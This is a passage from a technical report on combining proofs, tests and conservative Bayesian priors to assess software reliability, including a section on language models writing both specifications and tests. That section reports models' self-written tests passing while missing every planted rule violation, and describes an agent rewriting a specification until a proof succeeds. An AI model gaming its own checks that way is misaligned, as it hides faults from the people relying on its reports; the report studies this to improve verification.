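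## How much a proof adds to test results

In the braking and drone studies, proofs and tests covered different components or different conditions. Engineers can also collect both kinds of evidence for the same claim. Suppose they want to claim that the braking car's controller has a pfd below 1 in 1,000. They prove that its code meets the specification, and they see no failures when they run it on thousands of randomly chosen demands. One would expect the two results together to support the claim more strongly than either does alone.

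*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) was an early attempt to calculate how much a proof adds to test results. In one example, an assessor has 10% doubt about the assumptions behind the tests and 10% doubt about the proof's assumption that the specification captures what the engineers required. Even if their assumptions hold, the tests leave another 10% doubt because the sample is limited. The tests alone then justify 81% confidence in the claim, and the proof alone justifies 90%.

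If the two sets of assumptions fail independently, the proof and the tests together justify 98.1% confidence. If they always fail together, the figure is 90%, and the tests add nothing to the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood thought independence unlikely. An engineer who learns that the tests misrepresented real use will probably wonder whether the team also misunderstood other things, such as the requirements.

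Their calculation keeps each doubt about the assumptions at 10%, whatever the proof and the tests show. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, let the evidence change those doubts and found that a successful proof can then lower confidence in a claim that the tests already support.

### Two argument legs and what connects them

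Their model has five main variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Does the assessor observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| S | The system's true pfd | No |
| Z | Whether the specification is correct | No |
| O | Whether the oracle is correct | No |
| V | Whether the system passes verification against the specification | Yes |
| T | Whether the tests show no failures | Yes |

The specification influences the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the oracle and the proof. If the specification is wrong, engineers tend to build a worse system, whoever writes the oracle may make the same mistake, and the prover still checks the code against the wrong specification. The true pfd influences both the proof and the tests, and the oracle influences only the tests. The proof and the tests don't affect each other directly, but they are connected through the specification and the pfd.

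With a correct oracle, a system with pfd s passes n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For the other cases, Littlewood and Wright make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every system passes verification against a wrong specification and tests judged by a wrong oracle. They also assume that the tests follow the operational profile exactly.

The model assumes the system has some chance of being perfect, so it suits the braking controller or the chatbot's encoded rules, but not the camera system, which is bound to fail sometimes.

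### One case by hand

In their simplest example, the assessor is 80% confident that the specification is correct. A system built to a correct specification has a 50% chance of being perfect, and one built to a wrong specification has a 20% chance. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) of an imperfect system follows a Beta(1, 999) distribution, with a mean of 1 in 1,000. The system passes 4,602 tests. If the specification is correct, verification is infallible, so only perfect systems pass it.

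The calculation needs three more figures, all of which follow from the Beta distribution:

- An imperfect system has a 0.999⁹⁹⁹ = 36.8% chance of a pfd above 1 in 1,000. Call this h.
- With a correct oracle, an imperfect system passes all the tests with probability 999 / (999 + 4,602) = 17.8%. Call this m.
- An imperfect system that has passed them has only a 0.999⁵⁶⁰¹ = 0.37% chance of a pfd above 1 in 1,000. Call this k.

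Let c be the chance that the specification is correct, u the chance that only the specification is wrong, and w the chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Let p and q be the chances of perfection under a correct and a wrong specification. Then

doubt after proof and tests = (1 − q)(u·m·k + w·h) / [c·p + (u + w)·q + (1 − q)(u·m + w)]

The numerator is the probability that a system passes everything and has a pfd above 1 in 1,000. The denominator is the probability that a system passes everything. If the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong, u is 0.2 and w is 0:

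0.8 × 0.2 × 0.178 × 0.0037 / (0.4 + 0.04 + 0.0285) = 0.022%

If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, u is 0 and w is 0.2:

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.368 / (0.4 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 9.8%

Littlewood and Wright report these two results, but not how much doubt would remain after the tests without the proof. Their general formula also gives that figure if the oracle is correct whenever the specification is, and if imperfect systems have the same distribution of pfds under either kind of specification. The comparison below uses 10,000 imaginary systems. The numbers in brackets show how many have a pfd above 1 in 1,000.

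| Specification and system | Before testing | Pass the tests, oracle always correct | Pass the tests, oracle wrong whenever the specification is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specification, perfect system | 4,000 (0) | 4,000 (0) | 4,000 (0) |
| Correct specification, imperfect system | 4,000 (1,472) | 713 (2.6) | 713 (2.6) |
| Wrong specification, perfect system | 400 (0) | 400 (0) | 400 (0) |
| Wrong specification, imperfect system | 1,600 (589) | 285 (1.1) | 1,600 (589) |
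| Doubt without a proof | 20.6% | 0.068% | 8.8% |
| Doubt with a proof | 9.8% | 0.022% | 9.8% |

The proof cuts doubt to a third of what it was if the oracle is always correct, but increases doubt from 8.8% to 9.8% if the oracle shares the specification's errors.

The only effect of a successful proof is to rule out imperfect systems with a correct specification. Of those that pass the tests, just 0.37% have a pfd above 1 in 1,000. When the oracle is always correct, these systems are still worse than the average system that passed, so ruling them out lowers doubt. When the oracle shares the specification's errors, the average doubt is 8.8%, and ruling them out raises it. The proof removes 713 systems, nearly all of them good enough, but all 589 bad systems with a wrong specification remain and make up a larger share of the total.

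### How little overlap it takes

Real cases lie between these extremes. The table shows how doubt depends on the overlap, the share of wrong specifications that come with a wrong oracle.

| Overlap | Doubt after tests alone | Doubt after tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 2.8% | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 8.8% | 9.8% |

The proof stops helping at an overlap of about 3%. Above that it raises doubt, but never by more than about an eighth. The amount of overlap matters far more, since the doubt left after both legs is more than 400 times as high with complete overlap as with none. An engineer would therefore gain more from making the oracle more independent of the specification than from deciding whether to add the proof.

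More tests would not help either. With complete overlap, doubt falls to a minimum of 8.7% after about 3,100 clean tests, then rises slowly towards 9.8%, because further tests rule out the same imperfect systems that the proof does. In this example, a proof has the same effect as an endless series of clean tests, and both are limited by the errors that the specification and the oracle share.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that every system with a wrong specification passes verification. In practice, a wrong specification often conflicts with the code, and the proof fails. If 15% of the systems with a wrong specification failed verification, adding the proof would no longer increase doubt, even with complete overlap.

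### When each leg covers the other's weakness

A proof and tests together can leave much less doubt than either alone. In Littlewood and Wright's most favourable example, the proof or the tests alone would leave 12% doubt, but together they leave 4.5%. The verifier in this example passes 4% of imperfect systems even when the specification is correct.

The assessor's beliefs about errors explain much of this improvement. The assessor assigns a 35% probability to the specification being wrong, 50% to the oracle being wrong, and 10% to both being wrong. If the errors were independent, the probability of both would be 17.5%, so in this example each error makes the other less likely. The paper describes the association as positive, with a covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities it lists give −0.075.

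The sign of the covariance between specification errors and oracle errors makes a large difference. With the same overall error rates and independent errors, the model gives 6.9% doubt after both legs. With a positive covariance of 0.075, it gives 9.1%, while the doubt after either leg alone stays at 12% or 13%. The published reduction to about a third therefore applies to an assessor who thinks a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle less likely. Few engineers would have grounds for that belief.

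In another of their examples, a more typical one, the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be correct. The chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. The proof alone leaves 12% doubt and the tests alone leave 7.4%. Adding the proof to the tests lowers the doubt only slightly, to 6.2%.

### Good news that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also searched by computer for beliefs under which favorable evidence has unexpected effects. In one case, the assessor begins with 80% confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so a proof that would raise confidence on its own lowers it when added to the tests.

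This assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct, with only 0.03% doubt, but gives the system just a 1% chance of being perfect. Verification should therefore fail more than 99% of the time if the specification is correct, whereas it always succeeds if the specification is wrong. A successful proof is thus evidence that the specification is wrong, and it raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. In this example, most systems built to a wrong specification fail very often, so the added doubt also lowers the assessor's confidence in the system.

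Tests alone can have the same effect. In another example, the assessor has 99.6% confidence in the claim and expects the system to fail on about four demands in 10,000, or about seven of 17,921 tests. When none of the tests fails, the assessor's probability that the oracle is broken rises from 0.6% to 47%. Because this assessor believes that wrong oracles usually accompany wrong specifications, confidence in the claim falls to 67%.

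The reasoning is sound, and engineers follow it informally. If a proof succeeds on the first attempt for software that everyone expected to contain bugs, a sensible engineer rereads the specification. The assessor can then use the review's findings instead of a suspicion that the specification is wrong.

Littlewood and Wright are cautious about how often such cases occur. They point out that some of the beliefs in their examples look unrealistic, including the near certainty that the specification is correct. In the example with 10,006 tests, the imperfect systems also tend to fail either almost never or almost always. The model leaves out evidence about the people who built the system, treats a specification as either right or wrong, and ignores errors in the operational profile. They say their results show only what might happen when real experts judge real systems.

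The model has only a handful of variables, yet its results surprised the people who built it. They warn that an assessor who entered the same beliefs into a software package would get one number for the final confidence and could easily miss that the proof had lowered it.

### The same evidence for a claim of perfection

Reversals are rarer when the claim is that the system is perfect. A perfect system passes every test, whether or not the oracle is correct, so clean tests can only rule out imperfect systems. Littlewood and Wright prove that clean tests therefore never lower confidence in perfection, with or without a proof. For the weaker claim about the pfd, clean tests alone can lower confidence, as the 17,921 tests did. The computer search found no case in which adding clean tests to a successful proof lowered confidence in this claim, but Littlewood and Wright have not proved that this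 never happens.

They do not prove a matching result for adding a proof to tests, but the same argument works if the verifier never rejects a perfect system, as in the example with 10,000 systems. With complete overlap, 4,400 of the 6,713 systems that pass the tests (66%) are perfect. After the proof, 4,400 of 6,000 (73%) are perfect. So the proof that reduces confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000 increases confidence in perfection.

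The two results are compatible because the 713 systems that the proof rules out are imperfect, but nearly all of them have a pfd below 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of the excluded systems would therefore be acceptable to an assessor who needs only a pfd below that level, but none would be acceptable to one who needs perfection. If a verifier sometimes rejects perfect systems, a successful proof can lower confidence in perfection too.

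### One language model writing the specification and the tests

Suppose the company asks a language model to encode the leave rule and to write test questions with expected answers. If the model takes "after a year" to mean calendar months instead of paid service, the encoded rule (the specification) and the expected answers (the oracle) will contain the same mistake, and the tests will pass. This is the case in the last row of the overlap table.

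*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, an engineering term for one cause that disables several safeguards at once. A second agent reduces the problem only if it does not pick up the first agent's interpretation from its code, explanations or tests. Reading the code seems to make an agent's tests worse at finding faults. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes how faults in generated code reappear in tests written afterwards, so the faulty code passes. Work cited in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found that the fault detection rate falls from 25% to about 14% when a model writes tests from faulty code.

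Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, gave three Claude models ten programming requests, each with a planted contradiction. In one, an online shop offered free shipping from $50 and also required that adding items should never lower the total. These rules conflict because a $49.99 order costs $54.98 with shipping and a $50.00 order costs $50.00. All three models noticed the conflict, and each resolved it differently. Each wrote between 134 and 745 tests, and all the tests passed, although every version broke one of the shop's rules.

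Over the ten requests, the programs contained 33 violations, and the models' own tests missed all of them. The models had instructions to keep working until their tests passed, so the tests were almost certain to end in a pass. Coding agents often work this way, and when they do, Littlewood and Wright's pessimistic assumption about a wrong oracle is literally true.

The assumption about specifications fits less well. In a second experiment, on four hardware designs, language models wrote formal properties from the written requirements without seeing the designs. Of the 98 properties, 54 differed in meaning from the requirement. A prover still accepted only 56 of 244 violated requirements, or 23%. If the violations were spread evenly over the properties, a wrong property let a violation through about 42% of the time, compared with the 100% assumed in the model. At that rate, the proof in the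 example with complete overlap would reduce doubt from 8.8% to about 5%.

Other results are mixed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on faulty programs and found that only about a quarter of the specifications were correct. Many of the wrong ones failed verification, often for reasons unrelated to the fault. In *AuXSpec* (2026), however, nine of 14 specification errors passed a proof before a human reviewer found them. The proofs showed that each specification agreed with an executable version, so they missed errors that appeared in both.

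How the agent responds to a failed proof may matter more than any of these rates. If it rewrites the specification until the proof succeeds, the rate rises back towards 100%, just as repeated attempts defeat a faithfulness checker. Developers can prevent this by letting the agent change the code but not the specification.

### How independent are two language models?

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model repeats its own mistakes. The model wrote many specifications for the same programming task. When two specifications were both wrong, they had exactly the same meaning 25% of the time on one benchmark and 10% of the time on a harder one.

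They then made the model write each pair in two artificial languages, designed to prevent the model from carrying the structure of one answer over to the other. The rates fell to 22% and 6%. The approach is promising, but even the lowest rate is twice the 3% overlap at which the proof stops helping in the worked example. The comparison is rough because the rates describe two specifications, rather than a specification and an oracle, and count only pairs in which both were wrong. If the second answer is often right when the first is wrong, the overlap will be lower.

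A vote can also select a wrong answer if the same mistake recurs often enough, as would have happened with Amazon's logging rule. In one of these programming tasks, eight of 30 specifications from one model contained the same mistake, and only five were correct.

The hardware experiment in *FCP* gives a more encouraging result. Shashank had two copies of the same model write the properties separately, with different instructions on style. When a requirement counted as met only if the prover accepted both versions, the number of missed violations fell from 56 of 244 to 10. If the copies' errors were independent, about 13 would have been missed, so there is no sign here that the copies shared more errors than expected by chance.

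In the programming requests, however, all three models resolved the planted contradiction the same way in nine of ten cases. A likely explanation is that separate copies make different slips, such as being one clock cycle out, but fill a gap in the request with the same guess. If so, separating the agents would protect well against slips but poorly against ambiguity. *Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves open whether separate contexts are enough or whether the models must also differ.

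The company can avoid much of this uncertainty by having its personnel department answer the test questions without seeing the encoded rule. The department might misread the handbook too, but it also decides real leave applications, so its reading of "after a year" is the one the system should follow. The checking methods described earlier, such as translating formulas back into English, also reduce the chance that the specification is wrong.

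### The philosophers' version of the problem

Philosophers of science have long held the variety-of-evidence thesis, that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that it has many exceptions, even when the sources of evidence are probably reliable.

In their model, a hypothesis has testable consequences, and sources report whether those consequences hold. A reliable source always reports correctly, while an unreliable one always gives the same answer regardless of the truth. In one example, the hypothesis starts at 50%, and the source of both reports is 75% likely to be reliable. Each consequence holds with probability 33% if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. A positive report on one consequence raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. If the same source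 then gives a positive report on a different consequence, the probability falls to 67%.

The second report is suspicious because both consequences hold only about 11% of the time, even if the hypothesis is true. A source that always answers yes is a better explanation for the two reports. The probability of such a bias rises from 39% after the first report to 67% after the second. A repeated report on the first consequence would have left the probability of the hypothesis at 79%, so the less varied evidence supports it better. An assessor who distrusts a proof that came too easily reasons the same way.

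In Claveau and Grenier's model, two sources with completely independent reliability always confirm a hypothesis more strongly than two whose reliability is completely shared, which should reassure engineers. A partial increase in independence usually strengthens confirmation too, but not always. They conclude that the thesis holds only as a rule of thumb.

In *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017), Stegenga and Menon give an example with no unreliable sources. Half of the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood; among the others, both figures are 40%. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together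 lower the probability to 33%.

They show that this cannot happen if the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Evidence from unrelated laboratory methods can still fail this condition, as the hair and the blood do. A proof and a test series fail it when they share a specification error. In the example with complete overlap, 29% of the bad systems and 68% of the good ones pass verification, so a proof alone is evidence for the claim. Among the systems that have passed the tests, 99.6% of the bad ones and 88% of the good ones pass verification, so a successful proof is then evidence against the claim.

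A shared source of error can also go unnoticed for years. Stegenga and Menon recount how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s used several microscopes and staining methods to identify a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. Most scientists now think the sample preparation created it. All the microscopes examined samples prepared in a similar way, much as a prover and a test suite may both start from one model's interpretation of a request.

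A proof may still be useful when it adds no confidence. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, which is how well a claim about the evidence would hold up if one of its assumptions were false. A second line of evidence can serve as a back-up if it does not rest on the same assumption. The controller proof provides such a back-up when the operational profile changes, but Littlewood and Wright's model cannot show this benefit because it assumes that the tests match real use.

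## Using conservative priors when little is known

Littlewood and Wright assumed in their worked example that the pfd of an imperfect system follows a Beta(1, 999) distribution, which specifies how likely every value between 0 and 1 is. Bayesian inference normally starts from a complete distribution like this, called a prior, which describes what the assessor believed before testing, but few assessors could defend one. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they predict often and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on safety-critical software sees comparatively few products and rarely learns the true pfd of the reliable ones.

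If tests produce many failures, assessors with different priors usually reach similar conclusions. Safety-critical systems should produce few or none, so the result can depend on parts of the prior that the assessor chose only to make the calculation easy.

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. The assessor states one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit such a belief, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the assessor's question. Any other prior that fits the stated beliefs would give an answer at least as favorable.

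### From confidence in a claim to a chance of failure

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to know the chance that the next demand fails. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, answer this for any confidence 1 − x that the pfd is at most y. If the claim is true, the worst possible pfd is y. If it is false, the worst possible pfd is 1, a system that fails every time. Therefore

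chance that the next demand fails ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, the result is 0.01001, or about 1 in 100. The doubt is a thousand times larger than the claimed pfd, so it accounts for nearly all of the result. Strengthening the claim to 1 in a billion at the same confidence would still give about 1 in 100.

The formula can be used to check a kind of reasoning that Bishop and colleagues had met in the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's protection software had an original target pfd of 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. At one stage, the argument seemed to be that because people were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. Under the formula, this requires 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000, which is more than most people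 mean by "reasonably confident". Extensive tests after the plant received its licence supported 1 in 1,000.

Even a few tests improve the bound considerably, because a system that always fails cannot pass one. With 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 1 in 2,000, the bound starts at 1.05% and falls to 0.057% after 50 demands without a failure. But it can never fall below 0.05%, the claimed 1 in 2,000. The assessor has not said how far below that value the pfd might be, so the worst-case prior places the full 99% probability at exactly 1 in 2,000.

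### What belief in perfection adds

To get a lower bound, the assessor has to make some claim about very small pfds. For a simple component with a proof, a probability of perfection may be the easiest claim to support. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable saying that the designers may have got a simple system completely right than saying that a complex one has a tiny pfd. A simple design and a proof are evidence for perfection, but neither indicates how often an imperfect system fails.

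Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, interpret a program's probability of perfection as a property of the process used to develop it. A finished program is either perfect or not, but the same process could have produced many different programs, and the probability is the chance that it produces a perfect one. For the leave chatbot, it would be the chance that the company's way of encoding and reviewing a rule gets the rule right.

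Strigini and Povyakalo combine this probability, P, with a record of n demands without a failure. They prove that the worst prior gives all imperfect systems the same pfd, q. A perfect system always passes n tests, and an imperfect one passes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so Bayes' rule gives

chance that the next demand fails = (1 − P) × q × (1 − q)ⁿ / [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)ⁿ]

The remaining task is to find the worst q. The tests would probably have exposed a system with a large q, and a system with a tiny q does little harm. The worst value is between the two, slightly above 1/n. A simpler bound follows by dropping the second term of the denominator, which can only make the result larger. Since q × (1 − q)ⁿ never exceeds 1 / (e × n), where e is about 2.718,

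chance that the next demand fails ≤ (1 − P) / (P × e × n)

With P = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the simpler bound is 4.1 in 100,000 and the exact maximum is 3.9 in 100,000. Other priors give very different answers from the same 1,000 demands:

| Prior | Chance that the next demand fails |
|---|---|
| Every pfd from 0 to 1 equally likely | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% chance of perfection, worst case otherwise | 1 in 25,000 |
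| 90% chance of perfection, every pfd equally likely otherwise | 1 in 9 million |

Strigini and Povyakalo warn against the prior in the last row, which leaves the assessor almost certain of perfection after 1,000 demands without a failure. The prior looks pessimistic because it gives an imperfect system an average pfd of 50%, but systems that bad fail almost at once, so the 1,000 demands rule out nearly all of them. It gives an imperfect system only a 0.1% chance of having a pfd below 1 in 1,000, the range in which 1,000 tests reveal little. An assessor who chose this prior to express ignorance would therefore be treating the most dangerous possibility as very unlikely.

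The same method works for longer periods of use, with a different worst q for each. After 1,000 clean demands and with P = 0.9, it gives:

| Further demands | Greatest chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% |
| Any number | 10% |

The last figure is the assessor's original doubt. Testing does not lower it, because an imperfect system with a small enough pfd can pass any series of tests and still fail eventually. But this figure is a strong guarantee for a system with a long life. To be 90% sure of no failures in 10,000 demands without relying on the system being perfect, an assessor would have to know that the pfd is at most about 1 in 100,000.

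A single failure invalidates the argument. It shows that the system is not perfect, and since the assessor has stated nothing else, the worst case is a system that fails every time. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a product with a reputation for being faultless fails, engineers normally take it out of service, look for the fault, and stop relying on the old argument.

### Where doubt about the formalization enters

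A proof alone can't justify a value for P, because the assessor has to subtract from 100% the doubt about anything that could still make the proved component fail. If the company has 2% doubt that the encoded leave rules match the handbook and 0.5% doubt about the solver, P is at least 97.5%, by the sum bound. If the rules and solver then answer 1,000 test questions correctly, the chance that they get the next one wrong is at most about 1 in 100,000. This figure covers only the proved part of the chatbot, so the testers must enter the facts themselves instead of having the language model translate them.

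When the doubt is small, the bound is nearly proportional to it. Halving the doubt therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of tests. In the Lean example, claimcheck lowered the doubt about a rule from 10% to 1.5%, which helps about as much as running seven times as many tests.

Tests lower the bound this much only if they can expose the error. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rule is wrong, and 3% of wrong rules come with expected answers that contain the same mistake. There is then a 0.3% chance of a shared mistake that the company cannot detect, however many tests it runs. In the worst case, a shared mistake makes every answer wrong, and the bound after 1,000 tests rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 300.

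The company can lower this bound by limiting how many questions a shared mistake could affect. If it can show that a misreading would affect at most 5% of questions, for example because the rest concern employees whose entitlement nobody disputes, the bound falls to about 1 in 5,000.

### Components that are bound to fail sometimes

Since nobody can believe that the braking car's camera system is perfect, an assessor can say at most that its pfd is probably no higher than some small value. This report calls that value a floor because the bound can't go below it. Zhao and colleagues call a system "quasi-perfect" if it is close enough to perfect for certain practical purposes. Strigini and Povyakalo need a similar idea even for conventional software, because years of operation without failure cannot prove that an earlier product had no faults.

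The effect of a floor is easy to calculate. If b is the bound for a system that might be perfect, and f is the floor, the new bound is

f + b − fb

The formula follows from splitting each demand into two hurdles. Every system, good or bad, has at least a probability f of failing at the first, so passing it reveals nothing about which kind of system this is. The second hurdle accounts for any additional failures, and the earlier calculation applies to it unchanged. With 90% confidence in a floor of 1 in 10,000, the bounds are:

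| Demands without a failure | Perfection possible | Floor of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.39 in 10,000 | 1.39 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 in 10,000 | 1.04 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 in 10,000 | 1.004 in 10,000 |

Running a hundred times as many tests lowers the bound a hundredfold if the system might be perfect, but only by about a quarter if it has this floor. To get much below 1 in 10,000, the assessor has to justify a lower floor. Earlier tests can provide the evidence, but those tests can't also count among the clean demands in the table.

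The lifetime guarantee is also lost. A system with a probability of failure on demand of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 demands, even though the assessor's stated belief about it was true. Further testing of a proved controller therefore does little good for the car as a whole once the camera's floor is much higher than the controller's bound.

### How far must a self-driving car drive?

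The method's best-known application is to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The research organization RAND calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) repeated the calculation for an assessor who already has some confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

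| Starting point | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| RAND's method, no prior belief | 275 million |
| 90% belief that the car is a hundred times safer | 69 million |
| 10% belief that the car is a hundred times safer | 476 million |

The worst-case prior puts all its probability on two rates, the engineering goal and a rate just above the human one. If an assessor starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal, the starting odds are 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence takes odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. If the assessor starts out 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to improve by a factor of 171. RAND's method is equivalent to requiring an improvement by a factor of 20, so the two methods agree when the assessor starts out about 50% sure.

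Even 69 million miles was a lot of driving at the time of the study, when the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. The assessor would also need good evidence for being 90% confident that the vehicle meets its safety goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. The requirements are much easier to meet for vehicles that work in restricted places such as farms. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, an assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs about 830 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 by RAND's method.

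After one fatal accident, the assessor with 90% belief that the car is good needs more miles than a classical test, rather than fewer. To claim a rate of at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, the classical test requires 243 million miles and the assessor needs 3.88 billion. Under the worst prior for this case, a good car would almost never have a fatal accident, so having one is strong evidence that the car is not good.

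The floor helps here because it limits how low the good car's fatality rate can be. Zhao and colleagues set it at one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, since even perfect software cannot prevent a tyre from bursting on a motorway. If the assessor could justify a floor a thousand times higher, 2.2 billion miles would be enough. Without any floor, no amount of driving could restore the claim after a fatality. The figure of 3.88 billion miles therefore depends on the floor, which is very hard to estimate.

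### The form of the worst prior

In all these examples, the worst prior consists of a few isolated points. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove that this holds in general for questions about surviving future demands. If the assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and states a probability for each, the worst prior has one point per interval.

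When there have been no failures, a single critical value determines where the points go. An interval that contains this value has its point there, and every other interval has its point at whichever end is closer to it. For the next demand, the critical value is about 1/n above the resulting bound. This is why, in the earlier results, the belief that the pfd is at most y is placed at y and the remaining doubt is placed slightly above 1/n. When there have been failures, there is also a second critical value, and points are placed away from it rather than near it. The theorem mainly saves computation, since a program can search for one or two numbers instead of searching through all possible distributions.

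Salako and Muhammad compare a uniform prior with a conservative assessment. Under the uniform prior, reaching 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands without failing takes 4,602 failure-free tests. In the conservative assessment, the assessor keeps only three probabilities from that prior: that the software's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The same confidence then takes 46,861 failure-free tests. If one test fails, the total rises to 9,229 under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the conservative assessment.

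The tenfold difference shows how much the uniform prior assumes without evidence. This prior gives a 99.99% chance that the pfd is above 1 in 10,000, spread over values that tests quickly rule out. As the assessor states probabilities for more and narrower intervals, the conservative result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

The worst-case prior depends on the question the assessor asks. Before any tests, the most pessimistic prior assumes that the system, if imperfect, always fails. Under that prior, however, a single success would make the assessor certain that the system is perfect. Zhao and colleagues also show that the worst-case prior for the average failure rate gives overoptimistic confidence in a bound on the failure rate, and vice versa. An assessor who changes the question therefore has to repeat the whole calculation.

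### Where does the 90% come from?

Critics may object that the method replaces an unjustified distribution with a single number that is also unjustified. If experts cannot judge the software's probability of failure on demand (pfd), it is not obvious why anyone should trust their 90% confidence that the software is perfect.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence for the probability that a system has no faults. One is the record of earlier products from the same process, such as similar systems that have run for years without a failure. The other is the share of faults that verification is known to catch. An assessor who also knows how many faults the process usually leaves before verification can calculate the chance that none remain. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that such data are not widely available and suggest that the approach may at first suit organizations that collect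 their own.

A company that uses a language model to encode thousands of rules may be in a better position than a builder of reactor protection systems, because it can measure its error rates on a sample of the rules. But a new version of the model may change those rates.

An assessor who has only a range for P, such as 80% to 95%, can use the lower end. After 1,000 demands without a failure, using 80% instead of 95% raises the bound from about 2 in 100,000 to about 8 in 100,000. This roughly fourfold increase is modest compared with the factor of 350 between the worst case and the uniform prior.

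### Results too pessimistic to use

Under a worst-case prior, even a long run of successful tests sometimes barely raises confidence. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) considers an assessor with 90% belief in perfection and 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the belief in perfection rises only to 90.9%. The tests can't distinguish a perfect system from one with an extremely small pfd, and the worst-case prior gives the latter as much probability as the assessor's beliefs allow.

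Their remedy is to exclude priors that no reasonable assessor would hold, before seeing the test results. For instance, few people believe there is a 20% chance that the pfd is exactly 0.1234. In one example, they allow only Beta distributions for the pfd of an imperfect system and exclude U-shaped ones, which make values near 0 and near 1 the most likely. The same 100,000 tests then raise the belief in perfection to 99.75%. The belief reaches only 90.94% if U-shaped distributions are allowed, so nearly all of the improvement comes from excluding them. An assessor should have a reason for excluding a prior other than wanting a better result.

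If software has failed at least once and the assessor has stated probabilities for only two intervals, the guaranteed chance of future success is zero, however many successes there have been. Salako and Muhammad defend even this extreme result, arguing that people who find it too conservative overlook how little the assessor has said. To get a useful result, the assessor needs evidence that the probability of failure on demand is probably very small but not zero.

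The bound can also be useful when it is too pessimistic to use as the final figure. Strigini and Povyakalo see no objection to a specific prior if there are strong reasons for it, and comparing its result with the worst case shows how much that result depends on the choice of prior. The comparison does not test the assumptions of a correct oracle and independent tests, which all the figures above require. Salako and Zhao found that even slight doubt about independence can substantially weaken the conclusions.

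Another option, proposed by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, is to limit the early use of a new system so that the risk stays acceptable, and extend it as safe operation adds to the evidence. An assessor who is 90% confident that the system is perfect might not accept a 7.3% chance of failure over 10,000 demands. But after 1,000 demands without failure, the risk over the next 100 is at most 0.37%, and if none of those fails, the assessor can recalculate and allow more.

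### Software that changes

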